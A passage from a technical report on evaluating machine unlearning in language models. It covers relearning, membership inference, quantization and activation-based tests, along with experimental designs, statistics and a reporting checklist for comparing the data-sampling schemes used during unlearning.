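Two follow-ups appeared in 2025. Members of the same team built BLUR, a benchmark for overlap between forget and retain data, and another group proposed SEPS, which measures how well a model separates the two. Broader evaluations have since included mixed queries as one of several indirect probes.

A double refusal is harder to interpret than a double answer. It might come from a general tendency to refuse, or from trouble handling two questions at once, so the original model should be given the same prompt as a control. The test is still relevant to modular sampling, which puts related forget and retain examples in the same update but never in the same prompt, so the model is never directly trained to refuse one question in a prompt and answer the other.

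### Relearning from harmless questions

Another test trains the unlearned model a little further on harmless data and checks whether the forgotten answers return. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, asked what kind of harmless data does this. Their main experiment used a Llama 2 7B model that had learned all of TOFU:

1. Unlearn 10 of the 200 invented authors with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, a method from 2023.
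2. Set aside the questions that ask for these authors' full names as the target.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on either other questions about the same authors or full-name questions about different authors.
4. Ask the target questions again and count the replies that contain the exact full name.

One target question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. A question in the same-author set asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and one in the same-form set asks for the full name of an author born in Taipei. The same-form questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the targets, compared with 0.23 for the same-author questions, by the edit-distance measure that Chang and Lee also used.

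Training on the same-form questions recovered more names than training on the same-author questions for all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the same-form questions recovered forgotten names, while training on the same-author questions recovered none. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other methods, but training on the same-form questions still recovered them completely.

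This is surprising because the same-author questions contain the names that count as a success, while the same-form questions contain none of them. An invented full name is almost impossible to guess, so lucky guesses are a much smaller problem here than in repeated sampling.

Yoon and colleagues propose that unlearning mostly damages the standard wording around an answer. In "The full name of the fictitious author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", unlearning raised the loss more on the opening words than on the name. Training on another author's name repairs the opening, and the model can then produce the old name.

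This kind of damage can raise FE. Take "Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence" and treat each word as one token. If the probability of each of the first five words drops to 0.05 but "Florence" stays at 0.90, the average answer probability is only 0.19. The score suggests substantial forgetting, but the model will still very likely name the city if it is given the first five words.

Similar wording may be only part of the cause of relearning. The same-form questions also ask for the same kind of fact, so the training may repair the model's general ability to link a birthplace and birth date to a name. Training on questions with the same wording but an unrelated kind of answer would help separate the two explanations.

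Earlier work on BLUR concluded that data on the forgotten topic restored knowledge most effectively. Yoon and colleagues point out that its datasets differed in size, so a fixed number of epochs gave some of them more updates than others, a problem that also affects the comparison of one-to-one with cyclic sampling. When they gave each dataset the same number of steps and recorded its best result, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared. On a Harry Potter task, even the dummy text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. They attribute this to similarity of form, but the average similarities on that task all fell between 0.18 and 0.19, too close together to explain much.

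The proposed remedy is to rephrase the forget questions. Rewording them with GPT-4o lowered the similarity between the forget set and the same-form questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on this more varied set, same-form training no longer recovered the names. Forgetting also took fewer steps and preserved more utility, with an average score of 0.31 on TOFU's retain set, compared with 0.16 for the original wording.

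Cyclic sampling always repeats a forget question in the same words. A sampler could replace some of the repetitions with paraphrases, which would vary the wording without increasing the number of updates. Nobody appears to have tried this with cyclic or modular sampling.

Yoon and colleagues report that refusal-based training, including DPO, is much more vulnerable to same-form relearning than methods designed for unlearning. Using LoRA for unlearning doesn't prevent the problem. Modular sampling's clearest advantage in the 2025 comparison came from DPO with LoRA, so that result most needs a relearning test.

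The timing of training on same-form questions also seems to matter. Chang and Lee found these questions useful as retain data during unlearning, but training on them afterward can undo the unlearning because the forget loss no longer counteracts their effect.

### Recognizing a forgotten text

Membership inference, which also counted toward the competition's score, looks for any trace of a text in the model, even if the model doesn't recite it. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that the usual attacks make unlearning look safer than it is, mainly because they average over many examples and pick them at random. Models memorize some examples much better than others, and random selection mostly picks easy ones.

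The RULI framework runs two tests on each example. The privacy test measures whether an outsider can distinguish a forgotten text from one the model never saw. The efficacy test measures whether an auditor can distinguish the unlearned model's response to the text from a retrained model's response. Both rely on shadow models, which are copies trained with the same procedure on data the tester controls. The tester unlearns the text from some copies and trains others without it, then checks which group the real model's response resembles more.

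After unlearning with a method based on gradient ascent, the attack identified up to 54% of the targeted seven-token sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen sequences. Random guessing would identify 1% at that error rate. On two image datasets, the attack identified at least 20% at the same error rate.

These are deliberately hard cases, so 54% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary deletion requests. But like the worst FE scores for individual people, they show failures that an average can hide.

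A successful attack shows that some trace of a fact remains, but the trace need not be the fact itself. If a model gives Varchi's real birthplace a far lower probability than any other city, an attacker can infer that someone tried to remove it. The extreme perplexities under GD could make such answers easy to recognize. Training for longer on each chunk likewise took the winning competition system from too little forgetting to too much.

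The main practical obstacle is the compute needed to train many shadow models. This is feasible for GPT-2 small, which Naderloui and colleagues used for text, but far harder for a model with eight billion parameters. The efficacy test also needs retrained models for comparison, which are rarely available for real deletion requests.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often compress a model before deployment by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. This can restore forgotten answers without any further training. A common version rounds a block of weights to multiples of

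$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, 4-bit rounding uses steps of 0.1. Suppose unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With 8 bits the steps are about 0.0055, and the change survives.

*QUAIL* (2026) attributes the return of forgotten knowledge after compression to rounding. When most of the weight changes from unlearning are small compared with the rounding step, compressing the unlearned model gives nearly the same result as compressing the original. Some weights do cross a rounding boundary and jump by a full step, so compression adds noise as well as erasing changes.

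Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a second explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They found that the forget loss changes sharply when the weights move a little, while the retain loss changes less. Rounding the weights can therefore push a model out of the narrow region in which it withholds the answer, while doing little harm to its other knowledge.

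On MUSE's news articles, they report that unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge on average, and about 54% after 4-bit compression. The table gives scores for individual methods before and after compression, with higher numbers meaning more recall:

| Method | Forget set, word for word | Forget set, knowledge | Retain set, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
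| GD | 0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| NPO without retain loss | 0 → 16.2 | 0 → 25.4 | 0 → 27.9 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |

Compression improved both retained and forgotten knowledge for every method except gradient ascent. This fits the idea that rounding partly returns the model to its state before unlearning. The improvement also shows that the NPO model without a retain loss hadn't permanently lost the knowledge, even though all three of its scores were zero. Gradient ascent stayed at zero throughout, so a thoroughly collapsed model also passes this test.

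Some methods fail less badly after compression. Wang and colleagues' remedy simulates rounding during training and updates only the layers most involved in forgetting. With GD, it kept the score for forgotten knowledge to 28.3 after compression, but word-for-word recall still reached 21.1. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports smaller effects of compression on its own method. After 4-bit compression, word-for-word recall rose by 4.7 points to 5.8 on the news articles and was almost unchanged on books. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by changing internal representations, reports no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits.

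The sampling scheme could affect whether unlearning survives compression, because the extra updates under cyclic and modular sampling may have moved the weights too far for rounding to erase the changes. The effect of rounding also depends on how the developer handles the matrices that LoRA adds. If the developer keeps them separate and compresses only the original weights, the unlearning changes are not rounded, but small changes can disappear if the developer merges the matrices into the weights first.

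### Evidence from inside the model

All these tests rely on inferring what a model knows from its outputs. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) try to target the stored knowledge more directly. Their method, ERUF, finds a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes prompts about one person from prompts about others. It weakens that direction, then trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the effect.

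To evaluate it, they combine two measures. The first is the percentage of replies that mention the person's name. The second, EL10, adds up the probabilities of up to ten words associated with the person over the first ten steps of an answer, then divides the total by the same total before unlearning. If a model rarely mentions the name but has an EL10 above 1, they classify it as obfuscation, which this report calls suppression.

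They also tried to recover the information through nine kinds of prompts, including nicknames, descriptions, other languages and mixed queries. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where such prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time before unlearning:

| Method | Replies with the name (%) | EL10 | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 72.7 | 0.82 | 74.6 |
| OPT-OUT | 50.0 | 1.62 | 54.4 |
| ReGLU | 1.5 | 13.13 | 72.1 |
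| ERUF | 1.1 | 0.05 | 20.2 |

ReGLU, which also works on internal representations, is a clear case of suppression. The name almost vanished from the model's replies, but the associated words became 13 times as likely as before, and indirect prompts recovered the information nearly three-quarters of the time. Anyone who counted only mentions of the name would rate ReGLU about as highly as ERUF.

EL10 is calculated from output probabilities, so it is a finer test of behavior but doesn't measure activations directly. Mahmood and colleagues call it a proxy and say it doesn't prove deletion. ERUF also has an advantage on this measure because its training penalizes the probability of the person's name, and EL10 can include parts of the name. The drop in recovery is more convincing, though a fifth of the attempts still succeeded.

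Researchers can't normally check whether unlearning changed the right parameters, because nobody knows where a model stores a given fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by deciding the location in advance:

1. Divide 1,200 synthetic people into six groups, and randomly assign each group its own 5% of the eligible parameters.
2. Continue training a model on a mix of ordinary text and personal data. Ordinary text updates all the parameters, but data about a person updates only those assigned to that person's group.
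3. Keep the people whose details the model has memorized, and use three groups as the forget set and three as the retain set.
4. Unlearn the forget set, then compare the parameters that changed with the ones that received the data.

Boglioni and colleagues built models with one and seven billion parameters and tested for email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licenses. The forget data occupy 15% of the eligible parameters, so picking parameters at random would be right about 15% of the time. Current methods did well when judged by the models' outputs, but they were highly imprecise about which parameters they changed, and attacks recovered the data. When the researchers specified which parameters to change, a simple gradient-based method erased the data well and resisted the attacks.

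That last result suggests that a simple loss isn't necessarily the obstacle to removal. It also limits what we can expect from better sampling, because only rearranging the examples gives the optimizer no direct information about where the facts are stored.

The main doubt about *LACUNA* is how closely it resembles an ordinary model. Normal training doesn't confine a person's data to a random 5% of the parameters, so a method might do better or worse on facts stored in the usual way. A method that changes the wrong parameters could still block or disrupt a fact, so the attacks are needed to show that the fact survived.

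### When suppression may be enough

Some uses of unlearning don't require removing the knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues cite an earlier definition that concerns only what a model generates. Under that definition, the model's replies to questions about the material to be forgotten, including paraphrased questions, should differ as much as possible from the unwanted answer. A model that still had the knowledge but reliably suppressed it would meet this definition.

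Withholding knowledge without erasing it may also be enough in practice for a chatbot whose provider keeps the weights private, because users can't retrain or compress the model themselves. If no prompt brings out someone's phone number, the remaining trace in the parameters poses little immediate danger to that person. The provider can add protection outside the model, such as filtering prompts, as *CURaTE* does, or setting a low top-p, which kept leakage on TOFU almost flat. Whether withholding personal data satisfies a legal right to deletion is a separate question that can't be settled by these tests.

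Some of the tests still matter when the weights are private. Users can ask a question a hundred times, combine it with another or describe a person without naming them. If the provider compresses the model to save money, it has to test the compressed version. If it sells fine-tuning, customers can still retrain the model. Yoon and colleagues point out that a provider could reject training data about a forgotten person, but would find it much harder to spot harmless questions that share only its form.

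## How to compare sampling schemes fairly

The schemes in the 2025 comparison differ in their pairs, forget frequencies, retain coverage and amount of training. To find out which of these differences matter, a team has to change them one at a time.

### Separating pairs, frequencies and coverage

The simplest design has three factors with two settings each. Retain partners are either related to the forgotten person or shuffled. Forget frequencies are either equal or as uneven as modular sampling makes them. Retain coverage is either full or limited to 98 examples. On the 2025 data, this gives eight kinds of run:

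| Pairs | Forget frequencies | Retain coverage | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Equal | Small | Fixed one-to-one, extended to about 73 epochs |
| Shuffled | Equal | Full | Cyclic |
| Shuffled | Uneven | Small | New |
| Shuffled | Uneven | Full | New: modular with shuffled partners |
| Related | Equal | Small | New |
| Related | Equal | Full | New: modular with equal frequencies |
| Related | Uneven | Small | New |
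| Related | Uneven | Full | Modular |

Every run should have 7,204 pairs, or about 900 updates, the same as four epochs of cyclic sampling. This keeps the average number of forget presentations the same across runs. Otherwise, a difference between two runs could be due to one having more training.

The table has no separate row for random one-to-one sampling. After 73 epochs, it would have used about 98% of the retain set and each forget example equally often, so it would be nearly the same as cyclic sampling.

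These are the most informative comparisons:

| Comparison | What differs | What a gap would show |
|---|---|---|
| Modular and modular with shuffled partners | Pairs | Related pairs have an effect of their own |
| Modular with shuffled partners and cyclic | Forget frequencies | Training more on some people changes the result |
| Cyclic and extended one-to-one | Retain coverage | A wider retain set helps, even without more training |
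| Extended and four-epoch one-to-one | Amount of training | The original runs were too short |

The first two gaps add up to the difference between modular and cyclic sampling. For example, if modular sampling with shuffled partners reached an FE of 0.80 with DPO, uneven frequencies would account for 0.10 of the 0.12 gap in the 2025 comparison, and related pairs for the remaining 0.02.

The three new runs with small coverage show whether pairing or frequency matters more when retain data is scarce. A team short of computing time could leave them out.

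The small retain set needs the same mix as the full one, which means about 20 direct neighbors, 62 indirect neighbors and 16 general questions. These need to be spread over all 20 people so that each person has related partners.

Shuffling has to move partners between batches, because swapping them within a batch changes nothing. The team should also randomize the order of the pairs in every run, so that an effect of order isn't mistaken for an effect of pairing.

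Equalizing forget frequencies is harder when using related pairs. A person with five forget examples needs about 368 pairs over the whole run. About 60 of these use general questions, and the other 308 have to use that person's own retain examples. If the person has 40 retain examples, the model sees each one about 7.7 times, and if the person has 110, about 2.8 times. Under cyclic sampling, it sees each one four times. Multiplying the retain losses by 0.52 in the first case and 1.43 in the second restores the equal total weight that retain examples have under cyclic sampling. Without this correction, equalizing the forget frequencies would also change which knowledge gets the most protection.

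### Matching runs on forgetting or retention

Runs with the same amount of training can still differ in forgetting and preservation. Under GD, modular sampling forgot less than cyclic sampling but preserved more, so neither scheme was better on both. Such runs are easier to compare when they match on one of the two.

Chang and Lee held forgetting constant by tuning every method to an FE between 0.65 and 0.75, then compared utility. This range is too wide for comparing samplers because its width of 0.10 is nearly as large as the 0.12 gap between cyclic and modular sampling under DPO. A width of 0.02 would be more useful.

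The alternative is to equalize retention first and then compare forgetting, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) do in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*. They measure both with extraction strength:

$$\text{ES}=1-\frac{k}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the correct answer, and $k$ is how many of its opening tokens the model needs before it completes the rest exactly. If each word of "Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence" is one token and the model needs the first four, its extraction strength is 0.33.

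The method works as follows:

1. Unlearn with each method.
2. Mix the parameters from before and after unlearning, using $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$.
3. Find the largest α between 0 and 1 that keeps extraction strength on the retain data above a chosen share of its original value, such as 95%.
4. Compare extraction strength on the forget data at that α.

With LoRA, this amounts to multiplying the unlearning adapter's changes by α, so it requires no further training.

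Mixing can reverse the ranking of two methods. In the raw TOFU results, gradient ascent had an extraction strength near zero on both forget and retain data, while NPO forgot less but retained more. After mixing, on the 5% task with Llama 2 7B, extraction strength on forget data was 0.70 for gradient ascent and 0.11 for NPO, compared with 0.77 before unlearning. Gradient ascent lost almost all of its forgetting when mixing restored its performance on retain data. The comparison is only approximate because retain scores still ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 across the six methods.

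Wang and colleagues prefer mixing to tuning because mixing changes the scores smoothly, works with any method and takes much less compute. They found that small changes in the training settings often had large effects, and that even intensive tuning could fail to restore the desired level of retention.

The same idea works with MU-T. Before unlearning, MU-T was 0.73 in the 2025 comparison, so a 95% threshold would be about 0.69. Under GD, modular sampling already meets the threshold at 0.70 and keeps its FE of 0.89. Cyclic sampling, at 0.65, would have to undo some of its changes to the model to reach the threshold, which would probably lower its FE of 0.97. Modular sampling would win only if cyclic sampling's FE fell below 0.89.

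Mixing can only weaken a run, so it doesn't replace equal training. For example, one-to-one sampling after four epochs would pass the threshold with α at 1 and still have an FE of about 0.36.

Which outcome to hold constant depends on the purpose. For deletion requests, comparing schemes at equal levels of forgetting seems more sensible, because preserving more general knowledge doesn't make up for leaving someone's data in the model. A provider with a fixed minimum for general performance might instead compare them at equal levels of retention.

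### Whole curves instead of one epoch

A single epoch gives one point on the trade-off curve between forgetting and retention. GD's results with cyclic and modular sampling in the 2025 comparison could lie on the same curve. If so, stopping cyclic sampling earlier might have the same effect as modular sampling.

Small changes in settings can move a run far along such a curve. When Peleg and colleagues used GD to make a model unlearn the Challenger disaster, raising the learning rate from 0.0000003 to 0.0000004 reduced the share of facts the model still revealed from 40% to 8%. Retain accuracy fell only from 45.8% to 43.8%.

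Their test of pairing shows why this matters for sampling. They trained five methods with and without matching the format of forget and retain questions. Two of these methods, JensUn and JensUn++, train the model to refuse, and PDU sets a constraint on the damage that unlearning may do. The table gives the percentage of facts still revealed by at least one question, and accuracy on the retain questions:

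| Method | Revealed, paired | Revealed, unpaired | Retain, paired | Retain, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 4 | 40 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| NPO | 12 | 28 | 39.8 | 42.9 |
| PDU | 36 | 72 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 49.1 | 46.9 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 50.5 | 48.0 |

Pairing looks very effective for the first three methods, but it also lowered their retention. Another paired PDU run put less weight on the retain loss. Its retention was 48.0%, the same as without pairing, and the model revealed 64% of the facts. At equal retention, pairing therefore reduces the share of facts revealed by 8 points, or two facts out of 25, rather than 36 points.

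For GD, linear interpolation between two paired runs gives about 29% revealed at the unpaired run's retention, compared with 40% without pairing. For NPO, no paired run retained as much as the unpaired one, so they can't be compared fairly. Only the two refusal methods show a clear benefit, since pairing improved their retention without increasing how much they revealed.

These results come from one topic and one model. They isolate the effect of pairing only if the unpaired runs used each forget question as often as the paired runs did.

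To draw a curve for each scheme, a team can save the adapter every 100 updates and calculate FE and MU-T for each saved version. That gives nine points per run without any extra training. If one curve lies above the other throughout, its scheme preserves more at every level of forgetting. If they cross, the better choice depends on how much forgetting the task requires. The team should choose settings and stopping points on a separate set of questions, because choosing them on the test questions would favor whichever scheme happened to do well on those.

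### Seeds, people and the worst score

Suppose a team unlearns the same 20 people with two schemes and calculates the difference in FE for each person. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of their average is

$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 0.022$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.047 in each direction. An average gain of 0.02, like modular sampling's under NPO, would have an interval from −0.03 to 0.07, so it would be indistinguishable from noise. A gain of 0.12, like the one under DPO, would have an interval from 0.07 to 0.17.

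The standard deviation of 0.10 is an assumption. If all 20 people improved under NPO, as Bushipaka and colleagues report, and the average gain was 0.02, the individual differences were probably smaller and more uniform than this assumption implies. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error would be 0.004, and the gain would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

Even then, the improvement could come from a lucky run. All 20 scores for a scheme come from a single trained model, so chance can raise them together. Repeating the training with different random seeds, which change the order of the pairs and the adapter's starting values, shows how large this effect is. With $n$ people and $S$ seeds, the standard error is roughly

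$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}}$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the differences between people and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the average difference between seeds. If $\sigma_p$ is 0.10 and $\sigma_s$ is 0.03, the standard error is 0.037 with one seed and 0.026 with five.

With 20 people and a standard deviation of 0.10 between people, running more seeds can't push the standard error below 0.022, because seeds don't add people. Detecting a true gain of 0.02 four times out of five would take about 200 people, twice as many as WPU contains. A team testing on only 20 people should therefore concentrate on larger effects.

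A fair comparison should report the lowest FE for any person alongside the average. Each person's score is noisy when it comes from only five questions, so the lowest of 20 scores tends to be too low. Averaging each person's score over the seeds before picking the lowest reduces this problem.

A fair comparison also needs a worst-case score across question wordings. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if none of its questions reveals it. After GD had unlearned four topics in sequence, the model revealed 13% of the facts under direct and indirect questions, 29% under reverse questions, and 38% under at least one of these question types.

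If a language model judges the answers, its errors add further uncertainty. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) gives 95% intervals for twelve methods and compares three judges. The overall pattern was the same with all three, although the judges could share errors.

A judge's reliability can depend on the question it is asked. In the study by Peleg and colleagues, people and the judge disagreed about whether an answer was gibberish in only 4 of 278 cases. But when the judge chose the better of two answers, swapping their order produced conflicting verdicts for 55% of pairs, excluding those it rated as ties both times. The researchers counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders.

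### What OpenUnlearning provides

Much of the code for these experiments already exists. OpenUnlearning has 16 evaluation measures that work across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and stress tests for relearning, compression and probing of the model's internal states. Bushipaka and colleagues used its code to combine DPO with a retain loss. Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 trained models, so a team can test a measure without training any models.

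Users can change the model, loss, dataset and measures through configuration files. Sampling schemes are not listed, so a team would have to write its own schemes. It would also need its own data, because none of the five included datasets assigns retain examples to the people to be forgotten.

The most unusual part of OpenUnlearning is a test of the measures themselves:

1. Train 30 models on facts about the TOFU authors to be forgotten, in formats such as biographies and paraphrased questions.
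2. Train another 30 on similar data without those facts.
3. Score all 60 models with the measure, and calculate the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it.
4. Check whether the measure still gives the same verdict on unlearned models after compression or more training.

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures in this way, using Llama 3.2 1B. For ROUGE, the probability in the third step was 0.79, so about a fifth of the time a model that never saw the facts would outscore one that had learned them. ROUGE scored 0.93 out of 1 for robustness to compression but only 0.48 for robustness to relearning, because many unlearned models picked the facts up again faster than a model that had never learned them.

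Wang and colleagues also found ROUGE to be a weak measure. They attacked models unlearned in 24 settings with jailbreak prompts, probing, relearning and random changes to the text, and checked how well each measure's scores before an attack predicted its scores afterward. ROUGE did worst under relearning, and extraction strength was the most reliable overall.

A third of FE comes from ROUGE-L, so these weaknesses matter when comparing sampling schemes. A team could apply the same test to FE on the 60 models before relying on it, and also report extraction strength.

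### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares sampling schemes should report:

- The lowest, average and highest number of presentations per forget example, and the total number of updates.
- The batch size, learning rate, optimizer and loss weights, and whether the team tuned them separately for each scheme.
- The size, mix and coverage of the retain set, and any overlap with the test set.
- The pairing rule and the order of the pairs.
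- Curves of FE against MU-T, the outcome used for matching and how close the match was.
- ROUGE-L, answer probability and cosine similarity separately.
- The number of seeds, confidence intervals, every person's scores and the lowest one.
- Results after repeated sampling, relearning and compression, with the original model as a control and a retrained one where possible.

The team should also choose its main comparison before looking at the results. With eight kinds of run, three losses and several scores, some differences will look convincing by chance.

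### Which sampler to start with

Until someone runs such an experiment, the choice of sampler rests partly on judgment:

| Situation | Default | Based on evidence | Based on judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable people | Modular sampling with equal forget frequencies | Modular sampling clearly beat cyclic with DPO and roughly matched it with NPO, in single runs | Equalizing the frequencies |
| Entangled topics | Cyclic sampling over a broad retain set, with question formats matched | Broad retain data helped most methods on SUITE, and matching formats helped some | Choosing cyclic sampling |
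| Requests over time | One chunk per request, with several retain examples per forget example | Chunks worked well in the competition, where all requests were known in advance | Making each request its own chunk |

Equal sampling frequencies correct the uneven training under modular sampling when the people are separable. If topics are entangled, the team can use cyclic sampling without having to decide which person a shared fact belongs to.

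When unlearning requests arrive over time, the main worry is that later training will undo earlier forgetting. Peleg and colleagues report a somewhat reassuring result: after JensUn++ had unlearned four topics one after another in Llama 3.2 3B, the model revealed no facts about the first three and 12% of those about the last. But JensUn++ trains the model to refuse, and the same sequence left 29% of the facts recoverable with NPO and 38% with GD. Evaluators should therefore retest all earlier requests after each new one.

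Saving up requests to unlearn them together has no clear advantage. With JensUn++, unlearning all four topics at once preserved slightly more knowledge than unlearning them in sequence but left slightly more of the target facts recoverable. People would also have to wait longer for deletion.

If a later request concerns someone who served as a neighbor for an earlier request, the team also has to remove that person's examples from the retain set. Otherwise, training will reinforce the facts it is supposed to remove.
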